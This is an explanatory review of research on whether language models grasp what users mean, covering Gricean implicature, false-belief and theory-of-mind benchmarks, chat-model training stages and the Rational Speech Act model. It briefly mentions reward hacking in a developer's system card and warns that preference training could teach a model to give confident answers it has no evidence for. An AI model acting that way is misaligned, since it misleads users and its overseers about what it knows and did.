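# Whether language models grasp what a user means, and what human feedback training changes

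## What a user says, what a user means, and how chat models are trained

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Most people use one as a chat assistant, where they type a request and the model writes a reply. People rarely put everything they mean into a request, so a useful reply depends on working out the rest. Pragmatics is the study of how context and purpose add to the literal meaning of words.

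*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) begins with an example in which a user asks "Have you seen my phone?" and gets the reply "Yes, I have seen your phone." The paper labels this reply "GPT-3", after an early OpenAI language model. The reply answers the literal question, but someone who asks this is almost always looking for the phone. Finding it is their communicative intent, meaning what a speaker is trying to get across or bring about by saying something. A person would be more likely to say "it's in your bag", so that the user doesn't have to ask a second question.

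The label is a little misleading. According to an appendix, the literal reply came from text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model that already had extra training to follow instructions. It was generated in May 2023 under a tight length limit. GPT-3 itself mostly produced nonsense for the same prompt, while text-davinci-001, another instruction-trained model, consistently did better. One reply proves very little about any model, and Ruis and colleagues use it only to introduce the problem.

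### Saying and implying

The standard account of the gap between saying and meaning comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that talk is usually a joint effort. His cooperative principle is that people expect each other's contributions to fit the accepted purpose of the conversation, at the point it has reached. Four groups of maxims spell this out, each with a parallel in practical work:

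- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. A mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, rather than two or six.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- Relation: be relevant. Someone in the middle of mixing a cake has no use for a good book.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. A helper should make it plain what they are contributing and get on with it.

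By these standards the phone reply fails on quantity. The user needs a location and gets a yes.

Because people expect all this of one another, they can convey things they never say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers, "I have to work." Alan assumes that her reply is relevant to his question. He knows she can't both work and go to the party, so he sees that her reply only answers him if she isn't going. He also assumes that she expects him to see this. Grice's term for what a speaker conveys without literally saying it is "implicature."

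Speakers can cancel an implicature. If Barb adds "But I might be able to leave early", she no longer conveys that she will miss the party, and she has not contradicted herself. In an example from Ruis and colleagues, "Eddie has three bicycles" normally conveys that he has exactly three, but the speaker can go on to say that he has ten. Context can also cancel an implicature. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, but as an answer to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" it may convey only that the speaker doesn't know. Any intention an assistant infers is therefore provisional, and the user's next message may cancel it.

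Maxims can also conflict. In one of Grice's examples, a traveller planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to be much use, so the traveller concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town and didn't want to say more than the evidence supported. Users presumably read an assistant's replies the same way, and take precise detail as a sign that the assistant has evidence for it.

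People often make requests indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry points out that when someone asks "Could you close the door?", the hearer usually closes the door rather than saying "Yes". The phone question works in much the same way.

Irony requires more inference from the hearer. A truck driver stuck in a blizzard tells a dispatcher in sunny Denver, "The weather's lovely." On Grice's account, the hearer notices that the statement is obviously false and looks for a related one that the speaker could mean, most naturally the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the dispatcher in this case may have no other information about the driver's weather, so the statement may not seem obviously false. A chat assistant is often in the same position. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) observed that the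 language models of the time had little direct access to most of the context people rely on. Its example was "it's nice out today," which could be an invitation, a contrast with yesterday or a joke about the rain.

An underspecified request leaves out information the hearer needs to work out what the speaker wants. Fried and colleagues describe a cook who asks for "the knife" when there is a butter knife, a bread knife and a steak knife. A partner in the kitchen can look at what is on the cutting board to work out which one the cook means. An assistant that has only the sentence must either guess or make what linguists call a grounding act, a conversational move that checks or builds shared understanding, such as a clarifying question.

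Grice's scheme has well-known weaknesses that matter to anyone who hopes to turn it into a procedure. It explains implicatures after the fact better than it predicts them. The reasoning that leads from "some athletes smoke" to "not all do" would equally lead to "it is not the case that several do", which hardly anyone means by saying that some athletes smoke. Speakers can also convey implicatures without being cooperative. A defendant who answers a question about the bank robbery with "I took my mother to the hospital that day" conveys a denial while trying to mislead the court. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory therefore drops the cooperative principle and holds that speakers aim to be as relevant as possible with the least effort for the hearer. Other critics, including Wayne Davis, treat many implicatures as customs that speakers learn from earlier speakers.

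If many implicatures are customs, as that last view suggests, a language model could learn them from text much as it learns idioms, without reconstructing anybody's reasoning. Learned patterns should help a model less in new situations if implicatures depend on fresh reasoning about a particular speaker. Some implicatures are probably customs, and others probably require such reasoning.

### Keeping track of what someone else believes

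Alan understood Barb because he had an idea of what she knew and what she expected him to work out. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for this ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason from those attributions.

The classic test of it uses a false belief. In the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. To answer "in the basket", the child has to keep Sally's belief separate from where the marble really is. Most three-year-olds say the box, and most five-year-olds get it right. The belief has to be false because, if Sally had seen the move, a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is.

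Explicit and applied theory of mind are easy to confuse. Explicit theory of mind is naming what someone believes, as in "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket." Applied theory of mind is using that belief to predict or judge what that person does. An assistant often needs both. A user who asks why an edited web page still looks the same may well believe, wrongly, that they saved the file. To reply well, the assistant has to notice that belief and address it.

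Much indirect language seems to need far less than this. Anyone who has learned that "Could you close the door?" is a request can respond to it without a theory of the speaker's mind. We therefore need experiments to find out how far weak theory of mind explains why models miss some meanings.

### From text predictor to chat model

Developers train a chat model in stages. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual order, though training recipes differ between models.

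The first stage is text prediction, or pretraining. The model reads a long run of text and predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Over a text of tokens u, training maximises

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use and Θ stands for its parameters. In words, training makes the text that people really wrote as probable as possible. The result is a base model, a language model with no training as an assistant. It may continue a user's question with an answer, with more questions, or with the next line of a short story, since all of these occur in its training text.

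Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, argue that this objective is enough for formal linguistic competence (knowing a language's rules and patterns) but not necessarily for functional competence (using language to get things done in the world). Functional competence improved less reliably as models grew, and they think this is why developers turned to more targeted training. Much of their early 2024 assessment of what models could do is now out of date. The distinction is still useful because a grammatical reply can miss the point of a request.

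The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on example requests paired with good replies. People write some of the examples, and larger models write others. The model is still learning by imitation. In the basic form of the method, the examples don't include a worse reply to the same request for comparison.

Preference optimisation supplies that comparison. A rater, who may be a person or a model, looks at two or more replies to the same request and picks the best one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a rater would prefer. The chat model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chat model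 from changing too much during this training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less so, relative to a frozen copy of the model. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but in its basic form it learns only from replies already in the dataset, whereas the reinforcement learning in RLHF keeps scoring new ones as the model changes.

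Whichever algorithm is used, either people or another model can compare the replies. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use another model, often a stronger one, sometimes giving it a set of written principles to apply. This is called AI feedback, and it works equally well for training a reward model or for DPO. Here "human feedback training" means only preference optimisation on people's judgements. Many experiments use DPO on AI feedback, so their results show the effects of training a model on another model's preferences. Training on human preferences may have similar effects, but this can't be assumed, because the judging model has its own biases and blind spots.

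Human raters usually don't know first-hand what the user meant either, because they are reading someone else's request. If the request is underspecified, the rater has to guess what its writer wanted, and that guess goes into the data as a preference. Raters also differ in taste, which van Duijn and colleagues count among the complications of the method.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a newer kind of training that replaces preferences with automatic checks where an answer can be checked. A program tests whether the code runs or the sum is correct and rewards the model accordingly. In one common version, group relative policy optimisation, the model produces several answers to the same problem and learns from how each compares with the others. This works well for mathematics and programming, but the program can only test the task it has been given. Code that matches the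 user's description will pass even if the user needed a different function.

### What developers disclose

Leading developers can now draw on all these signals, but outsiders know more about which signals they use than about how much weight each one gets. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report published with the release, describes later training aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Paid workers contribute through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and the training data include text that other models generated. The card also discusses reward hacking (scoring well without properly doing the task) in reinforcement learning environments. Its description of the training process does not give the weight of each signal. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*,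 a December 2025 disclosure collected by Stanford's research centre CRFM, also lists both human annotation and model-generated data.

Like Anthropic, other commercial developers seldom publish their whole training procedure, as van Duijn and colleagues note. Ruis and colleagues had already found that the exact method behind OpenAI's instruction-trained models was unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which part of the training made a commercial model better or worse at understanding what its users mean. Open models such as OLMo, whose developers publish the whole training pipeline, are much easier to study. But they are mostly smaller, so results from them may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

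### Three questions about one reply

If a current assistant did answer "Yes, I have seen your phone," there would be at least two possible explanations. The model might have taken the question literally, or it might have registered that the user wanted to find the phone but not used this in its reply. The reply alone would not be enough to tell which happened.

The first question is whether a model infers the user's intention. Researchers can ask it what a speaker meant, or look for that information in its internal activity. The second question is whether the model acts on the intention, which has to be judged from its replies. The third is what training changes in each, which requires comparing the same model before and after a given stage. A stage might improve the inference without changing the replies. It might also teach a model to write "it's in your bag" because raters like confident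 answers, even when the model has no information about where the phone is.

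## How well models read indirect language and track other people's beliefs

Most tests of whether a model infers what people mean use short written stories. In some, a character makes an indirect remark and the model has to work out what the character meant. In others, a character misses an event and the model has to work out what that character now believes.

### Irony, hints and other indirect remarks

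Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, compared seven models with 374 people on English multiple-choice questions. The questions covered seven phenomena:

- White lies. Henry turns off the television and picks up a textbook shortly before his mother comes in. She asks what he has been doing, and he says, "Reading."
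- Indirect requests. Nate's wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?"
- Irony. A father says "Oh, it is so pleasant here" while his children fight in the back of the car.
- Flouted maxims, where a speaker breaks one of Grice's maxims so openly that the hearer looks for a reason. Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane answers, "The latte is unbelievable here."
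- Metaphor. "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts."
- Humour. The model picks the funniest ending for a joke.
- Coherence. The model decides whether two sentences make a coherent story.

The wrong answers let researchers see what kind of mistake a model makes as well as how often it makes one. For the garbage question, the correct answer is that she wants Nate to take the garbage out. One wrong answer is the literal reading, that she wants to know his plans. The others share a word or an association with the story, for example that she wants him to bring his friends over.

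The models ranged from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model that wrote the literal reply about the phone. The three smallest did no better than chance. Text-davinci-002 and Flan-T5 XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, beat chance on every task and nearly matched people on some. Models did worst on humour, irony and flouted maxims. Text-davinci-002, for example, chose the right ending for a joke only 55% of the time.

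When the better models made mistakes, they usually chose the literal reading. People did too, though less often than text-davinci-002. Hu, Floyd and colleagues concluded that these models probably got the basic meaning of the sentence right but failed to work out the indirect meaning.

The researchers also removed the stories and kept only the remarks and the questions. For both models and people, accuracy fell most for irony, followed by white lies and flouted maxims. It fell much less for indirect requests and metaphors. This fits the view that some implied meanings are set by custom. "I am getting cold" works as a request almost anywhere, but nobody can tell that "It is so pleasant here" is ironic without knowing about the fighting children. When the researchers instead shuffled the words of the stories, the best models still did reasonably well on every task except metaphor. These models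 may have relied more on individual words that hinted at the answer than on what the sentences meant. The researchers did not test people on the shuffled stories, so there is no human score to compare.

In this design, the literal reading was wrong whenever a question offered one, so a model could score well just by avoiding literal answers. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) uses a stricter test, with 240 items in matched pairs that use the same sentence literally in one context and indirectly in another. For example, "It's nice outside" gives information to someone who has asked about the weather, but in another conversation it is a request. A model has to use the context to get both right. *DRInQ* (2026) tests implicature in a similar way, with controlled changes of context.

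Models after text-davinci-002 improved on indirect requests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on them in a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). Sarcasm seems to have been harder. *Sarc7* (2025), a benchmark built on seven types of sarcasm, describes models as generally poor at recognising and producing it, but the research it cites for this dates from 2024 and covers models that developers have since replaced.

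In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list what each character in a story believes. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 were often weaker on stories about hints, jokes and sarcasm than on classic false-belief stories, but often relatively strong on scalar implicature, the step from "some" to "not all". This evidence is indirect, because a model can understand a joke and still leave something out of the list. But it suggests that jokes and sarcasm, already weak points in 2022, were still among the harder cases for models released in 2024 and 2025.

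Much less is known about languages other than English. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of test materials, found that most are in English and that the few in languages such as German and Korean focus on regional contexts. Newer benchmarks are starting to fill this gap, including *VakyArth* (2026), which covers Indic languages, and *PILAPS* (2026), which is bilingual. Another new benchmark, *CEI* (2026), focuses on indirect speech in everyday social situations.

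Grading is also a problem outside English. *VakyArth* cites a 2024 evaluation of 30 models in ten Indic languages, in which models acting as judges agreed poorly with people about culturally nuanced replies. In its own translation test, scores from COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, also diverged from people's judgments of how well translations conveyed what speakers meant. A good automatic score in one of these languages may therefore be a poor guide to whether native speakers would accept the model's reading. Good English scores may not carry over to other languages either, since hints and politeness depend heavily on local custom.

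### The dispute over false beliefs

Early tests of theory of mind gave conflicting results, which Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) summarise in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*. Sap and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 stories like those in the Sally-Anne test. It answered almost all the factual questions correctly but only 60% of the questions about beliefs. Kosinski (2023) then wrote new false-belief stories and tried them on successive OpenAI models. GPT-3 solved 40%, text-davinci-002 70%, text-davinci-003 90% and GPT-4 95%. Typical seven-year-olds solve about 90% of such tasks.

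Kosinski controversially concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone designing it, or the classic tests do not measure it in people. His figures changed between versions of the paper. In the version published in 2024, GPT-4 scored 75%, about the level of a six-year-old.

Tomer Ullman (2023) objected that small changes to the stories made a model fail. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she will believe it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but models still predicted that she would believe the label. A model that worked out what Sam could see should have changed its answer. Text-davinci-003 failed on eight such alterations, and Ullman argued that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates".

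Ullman had assumed that people would find his versions easy. Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on altered stories, though Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that models did significantly worse than people. So some of the models' drop in accuracy comes from the altered stories being harder for everyone. The rest is still evidence against the early models, and another study of 15 models on six tasks found that none performed well when the tasks were altered in this way.

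To go beyond one kind of story, Jones and colleagues assembled EPITOME, a set of six tasks from psychology, and gave people and models the same materials. Their main model was text-davinci-002.

| Task | What it requires | Text-davinci-002 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Work out where a character thinks an object is | 74% | 83% |
| Recursive mindreading | Follow beliefs about beliefs, up to seven levels deep | 73% | 85% |
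| Short story | Infer characters' mental states from a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
| Strange stories | Explain why someone said something they did not literally mean | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect request | Decide whether a remark is a request, given what the speaker knows | 50% | 62% |
| Scalar implicature, first experiment | Interpret "some", given what the speaker has seen | 25% | 56% |
| Scalar implicature, second experiment | The same, with "some" replaced by numbers | 45% | 72% |

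The indirect request task shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Someone says "It's cold in here" in a room where the heater is broken. A speaker who doesn't know it's broken may well be asking someone to turn it on, while one who does know is probably just complaining. People were less likely to hear a request when the speaker knew about the broken heater. Text-davinci-002 treated every remark as a request, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The difference between its accuracy and people's was not statistically significant, but only people's answers changed reliably with what the speaker knew.

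Scalar implicature caused a similar problem. David orders three pizzas and says that some of them have cheese in the crust. If he has looked at all three, "some" suggests that not all of them do, but if he has looked at only two, he may not know about the third. Text-davinci-002 failed to draw the implicature even when David had seen every pizza. People's answers didn't fully follow the expected pattern in the first experiment, perhaps because the wording was ambiguous, but they did in the second.

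Jones and colleagues suggest that models may particularly struggle with pragmatic inferences that depend on what a speaker knows. This would matter a lot for an assistant, since a user's request often depends on what the user knows. However, the evidence in EPITOME comes mainly from one 2022 model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) studies more broadly how language models integrate theory of mind and pragmatics.

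### What newer models can do

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, solves the simple false-belief story almost perfectly. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume from Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot repeated a 2007 experiment by the psychologists Birch and Bloom. Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves it to another container and then rearranges all four containers. For each container, the model has to give the probability that Alice will look there first.

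Birch and Bloom designed the experiment to measure the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to let their own knowledge distort their judgement of what others believe. People who knew which container the violin was really in gave that container a probability 11 percentage points higher, and the effect grew by another 15 points when that container was a sensible place for Alice to look. GPT-5 showed no such bias, giving the blue container about 100% in every condition.

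Two older OpenAI models did much worse. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12 to 35%, because it tended to answer where the violin could be rather than where Alice would look. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when the story didn't reveal the new location and about 77% when it did. Some of GPT-4o's errors came from assuming Alice would go to where the blue container used to be.

By the logic of the task, GPT-5 did better than people, but an assistant also needs to predict what people will think. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 how average participants would answer, it predicted 80 to 85% for the blue container, while participants had given 59 to 71%. The model overestimated how well people set their own knowledge aside, a mistake that could matter when it explains something to a beginner or helps a user guess what a colleague knows.

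Smaller open models track beliefs less well. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 of them on the false-belief passages from EPITOME. In some versions of each passage, a character sees an object being moved, and in others the character doesn't. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new locations as the ending of the last sentence. In 14 of the 41 models, these probabilities changed reliably depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best models reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people. The average across models was 56.4%, not far above chance.

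Larger models tended to be more accurate, by about eight percentage points for a tenfold increase in the number of parameters, although the best result came from OLMo 2 13B and not from the largest model in the main sample. Trott and colleagues left out closed commercial models, so their results don't cover the models that most people use. The results are still relevant to experiments on training, many of which rely on open models of about this size.

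In all these tests the model only reads about events. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models control over the events. The model receives a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. It can move people between rooms, move objects and change their state, but it can't tell Liam anything, so it has to control what he sees. Some goals involve a belief about another person's belief, and some combine two or three beliefs.

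The researchers also turned each task into a set of ordinary questions about a story in which the same beliefs come about. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. For the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, their counts give these success rates:

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
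| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at answering questions but worst of these four at acting. Two older Claude Haiku models almost never succeeded by acting. GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants, who completed the tasks in a click-and-drag interface. GPT-5's success varied more than people's did across settings, such as a hotel or a military base.

The gap suggests that a model that can answer questions about beliefs may not be able to use them. But acting also requires planning, and a model may correctly identify what Liam needs to see and still make a mistake in arranging it. Even for GPT-5, the two versions did not measure quite the same thing. It completed 74 tasks by acting but failed the matching questions, and did the reverse on 62. Every model, like the human participants, did better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which require hiding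 something as well as letting someone see what is there.

### What a high score can show

Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that much of the dispute comes from two different ideas of what it means to have theory of mind. On the behavioural view, a model has theory of mind if it infers the same mental state from an action as people do. On the computational view, the model must infer the mental state in the way people do.

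They compare this with multiplication. A program with a large enough table of answers can multiply correctly without any method of multiplying, but it will fail on the first pair of numbers missing from the table. In their view, most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching answers, while most objections are about the computation, so both sides can be right. They want tests to aim at computation.

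How a model gets its answers matters even to someone who only wants a useful assistant, because no test can cover every conversation and the method affects whether the model will also get new cases right. Using a shortcut doesn't prove that a model has nothing like human understanding. Jones and colleagues point out that people are also sensitive to patterns in language and may exploit the same flaws in a test. They favour testing models in many different situations, to see whether an explanation in terms of mental states keeps predicting what the models do.

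A common reason for a misleadingly high score is that the model saw the test in training. Hu, Sosa and Ullman call one form of this "training away". Researchers publish a story that a model gets wrong, the developer trains the model on it, and the next version gets that story right without being any better at reasoning about beliefs. Outsiders can't rule this out for closed models, which is one reason Hu and colleagues recommend open models that stay fixed.

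Jones and colleagues wrote new scalar implicature stories and found no sign that the other EPITOME datasets were in their model's training data. Writing new items solves only part of the problem, because training data also includes discussions of the experiments. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict people's answers, 46 to 62% of its written reasoning traces mentioned research findings, such as studies in which 80 to 90% of people choose the original container. Those studies mostly used two containers rather than four. GPT-5 may have worked out Alice's belief itself, but it could also have drawn on the many published discussions of this kind of puzzle.

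Word statistics can also produce right answers. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. In a subtler case, Trott and colleagues found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". This may be because people often write "thinks" about beliefs that are uncertain or wrong.

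The effect of a word like "thinks" on people fell in the middle of the range for the 41 models, so language statistics could account for it. What John had actually seen affected people more than it affected any of the models. At least for these models, experience with text seems to explain the effect of wording better than it explains people's ability to keep track of who saw what.

The answer format also affects how hard a test is. A multiple-choice test includes the correct interpretation, so the model only has to recognise it, whereas a user's message comes with no list of interpretations. Free answers are not always harder, however. Text-davinci-002 did about as well as people on both EPITOME tasks that asked for written explanations. In the strange stories, though, the prompt had already told the model that the character's statement wasn't true, so it only had to explain why someone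 would say it. It is harder for a model to reply freely when it must first notice that a remark isn't literal, or to apply a belief it can name, as SimpleToM requires.

Low scores can also mislead. A model might fail the story of the transparent bag because it doesn't connect "transparent" with being able to see inside, even if it can reason about beliefs. Difficult stories also include details that readers may take as hints. If a story says that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may assume this matters and conclude that Sam must be relying on the label. Hu, Sosa and Ullman therefore recommend adding control questions that test the other skills a story requires, and collecting scores from people on the same items.

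### Where theory of mind is still weak

Longer stories make it hard to tell where a model goes wrong. It may misread an event, lose track of where things are, or get both right and still draw the wrong conclusion about what a character believes. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to separate these possibilities. In their method, a language model translates the story into a list of simple actions. An ordinary program then carries out each action that is possible and records where everything is and who has seen or heard what. The language model then answers the question, given this record.

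Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better with the record. On FanToM, a benchmark of conversations in which some participants miss part of what is said, it scored 40.5% when it reasoned step by step on its own and 79.3% with the record. On MuMa-ToM, which mixes conversations with physical actions, its score rose from 58.6% to 88.6%. The paper gives human scores of 87.5% on FanToM and 93.5% on MuMa-ToM. The comparison with humans on FanToM is rough, because Jones and colleagues report the same human score for that benchmark's hardest measures.

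Yi and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mainly test parsing and event tracking, more than reasoning about beliefs. That conclusion depends on how one defines reasoning about beliefs. Their program records what each person has seen and heard, which many people would count as part of theory of mind. An assistant needs to track this anyway, for instance to remember which of two colleagues has heard about a change of plan. Even with their method, GPT-4o sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from a correct record, as it did in 27 of the 40 errors that the researchers examined.

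Bawatneh and colleagues looked for the same kind of weakness by scoring beliefs one at a time. They took 895 short stories from an existing benchmark and built a reference list of 22,343 statements, covering both the facts of each story and what its characters believe. In the first stage a model writes its own list, and another model checks how well it matches the reference. The score combines precision P, the share of the model's statements that match the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference that the model found:

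F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, 61.6 out of 100, and answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma 3 27B came second at writing the lists but last of nine models at answering the questions. The researchers also found cases that an ordinary test would miss, where a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was away.

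The score of 61.6 is approximate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and in a trial on 21 stories its lists scored only 72.9 against human ones. GPT-5 judged the matches. When Llama 3.3 judged them instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the order of the models stayed much the same. The relative results are therefore more reliable than the scores. Models were better at listing the facts of a story than at listing what particular characters believed about them.

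In the second stage, models received the reference beliefs and labelled each one, for example as true or false. This avoids most of the problems with matching, and Claude's labels had agreed with human ones 94% of the time in the trial. One label records whether information is private to one character, shared between some of them or public. The ten models got this right only 56 to 75% of the time, and most did worse when the information was shared. Most also did worse on beliefs that a reader has to infer than on beliefs that the story states. Accuracy was slightly higher for the more deeply nested beliefs about other people's beliefs (75.3%) than for simple beliefs about the world (72.2%).

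The models in these tests are weakest at theory of mind when they have to keep track of who knows what in a story or conversation. Most are also poor at using people's beliefs to plan, especially when the goal is to make someone believe something false, though GPT-5 is a clear exception. Small open models still often fail even the basic false-belief task. GPT-5 solves that task almost perfectly, but about a third of the time in the test by Bawatneh and colleagues, it mislabelled who had access to a piece of information.

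## Whether weak tracking of minds explains missed meaning

Many models misread jokes and sarcasm, and most lose track of who knows what. The second failure may cause the first. Testing this requires knowing where a speaker's beliefs affect what a sentence conveys. The rational speech act model (RSA), a mathematical account of implicature from linguistics and cognitive science, shows where they do.

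### From "some" to "not all"

RSA treats a conversation as two people reasoning about each other. The speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will take them, and the listener works out the meaning by asking why the speaker chose those words (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021, *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*). This reasoning could continue forever, so the model starts with an imaginary listener who takes everything literally.

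Let s be a possible state of the world and u something the speaker might say. After hearing u, the literal listener believes

L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) · P(s)

P(s) is how likely state s seemed beforehand, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is literally true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities are the values of the right-hand side for every option, scaled to add up to 1.

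The speaker knows the true state and prefers words that would lead the literal listener to it:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of the words, such as their length. The number α measures the speaker's rationality, meaning how consistently they pick the most useful words. Finally, the pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice:

L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) · P(s)

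Three of Grice's maxims follow from the formula for the speaker. The speaker it describes never says anything false (quality), prefers more informative words (quantity) and prefers words that take less effort to say (manner). Some researchers also use the formula to interpret how human feedback training changes a chat model.

Suppose a user writes, "Some of the tests pass." Either some but not all pass, or all do, and the assistant considers these equally likely before reading the message. "Some" is literally true in both cases. The only other word the user could have chosen is "all". In this example, α is 1 and both words have a cost of zero.

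A literal listener who hears "some" gives each state a probability of 0.5, and one who hears "all" is certain that all the tests pass. When all of them do pass, "all" is therefore twice as useful as "some", and the speaker is twice as likely to say it:

| True state | Speaker says "some" | Speaker says "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Some but not all pass | 1 | 0 |
| All pass | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The pragmatic listener combines these figures with the starting probabilities:

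L₁(not all | "some") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

So the assistant should be fairly confident, but not certain, that some tests fail. With a more consistent speaker, that probability would be higher, rising to 0.83 if α is 2 and to 0.94 if α is 4.

How much "some" tells a listener also depends on prior expectations. If the assistant had started out 90% sure that all the tests pass, and the speaker's choices stayed the same, "some" would raise the probability of a failure only from 10% to 25%. People seem to rely on such expectations less than the basic model predicts. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) describes one explanation, which is that listeners take an unexpected "some" as a sign that the situation is unusual and set their normal expectations aside.

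### What the speaker could know

All this assumes the user knows whether all the tests pass. Suppose the test run crashed partway, so the user knows only that some passed. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, extended the model to speakers with incomplete knowledge. An unsure speaker averages the value of each word over all the states they think possible. "All" is false in some of those states, and there a literal listener who heard it would give the true state a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average is too, and the user never says "all".

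The user would now say "some" in either state, so the assistant learns nothing new from the word, and the probability of "not all" stays at 0.5. If the assistant thinks there is an even chance that the user has seen the full results, the formula gives 0.6.

Interpretation depends on theory of mind here because the result changes with what the assistant thinks the user knows, even though the sentence and the literal meanings of its words stay the same. At 0.75, the assistant could reasonably offer help with the failing tests. At 0.5, it might do better to suggest finishing the run. An assistant that ignored what the user could know would respond to a failure that the user had not reported.

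In the traditional, non-mathematical account, too, a listener can only get from "some" to "not all" by assuming that the speaker is well informed about the stronger statement. Degen calls this the competence assumption. The speaker's purpose also matters. If someone has just asked whether any of the tests pass, "some" and "all" both answer the question, so the speaker has less reason to say "all", and "some" conveys "not all" more weakly.

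Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested whether people interpret "some" in this way. In one of their stories, Laura's company receives letters that almost always contain cheques, and three have arrived today. Laura says that she has looked at two of them and that some of the letters have cheques inside. Fifty participants divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of cheques.

When Laura had looked at all three letters, people bet much less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, this difference disappeared. People misjudged what Laura knew quite often, and the main comparisons left out those people's responses. When she had looked at two letters, people still bet $35 on average that she knew the exact number.

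A second experiment used number words. If Laura has looked at two letters and says that one of the letters has a cheque inside, she has presumably seen one with a cheque and one without, so there can't be three cheques, but there could be two. As this reasoning predicts, people bet significantly more on one cheque than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two. A fixed rule that "one" means "exactly one" would not produce this pattern.

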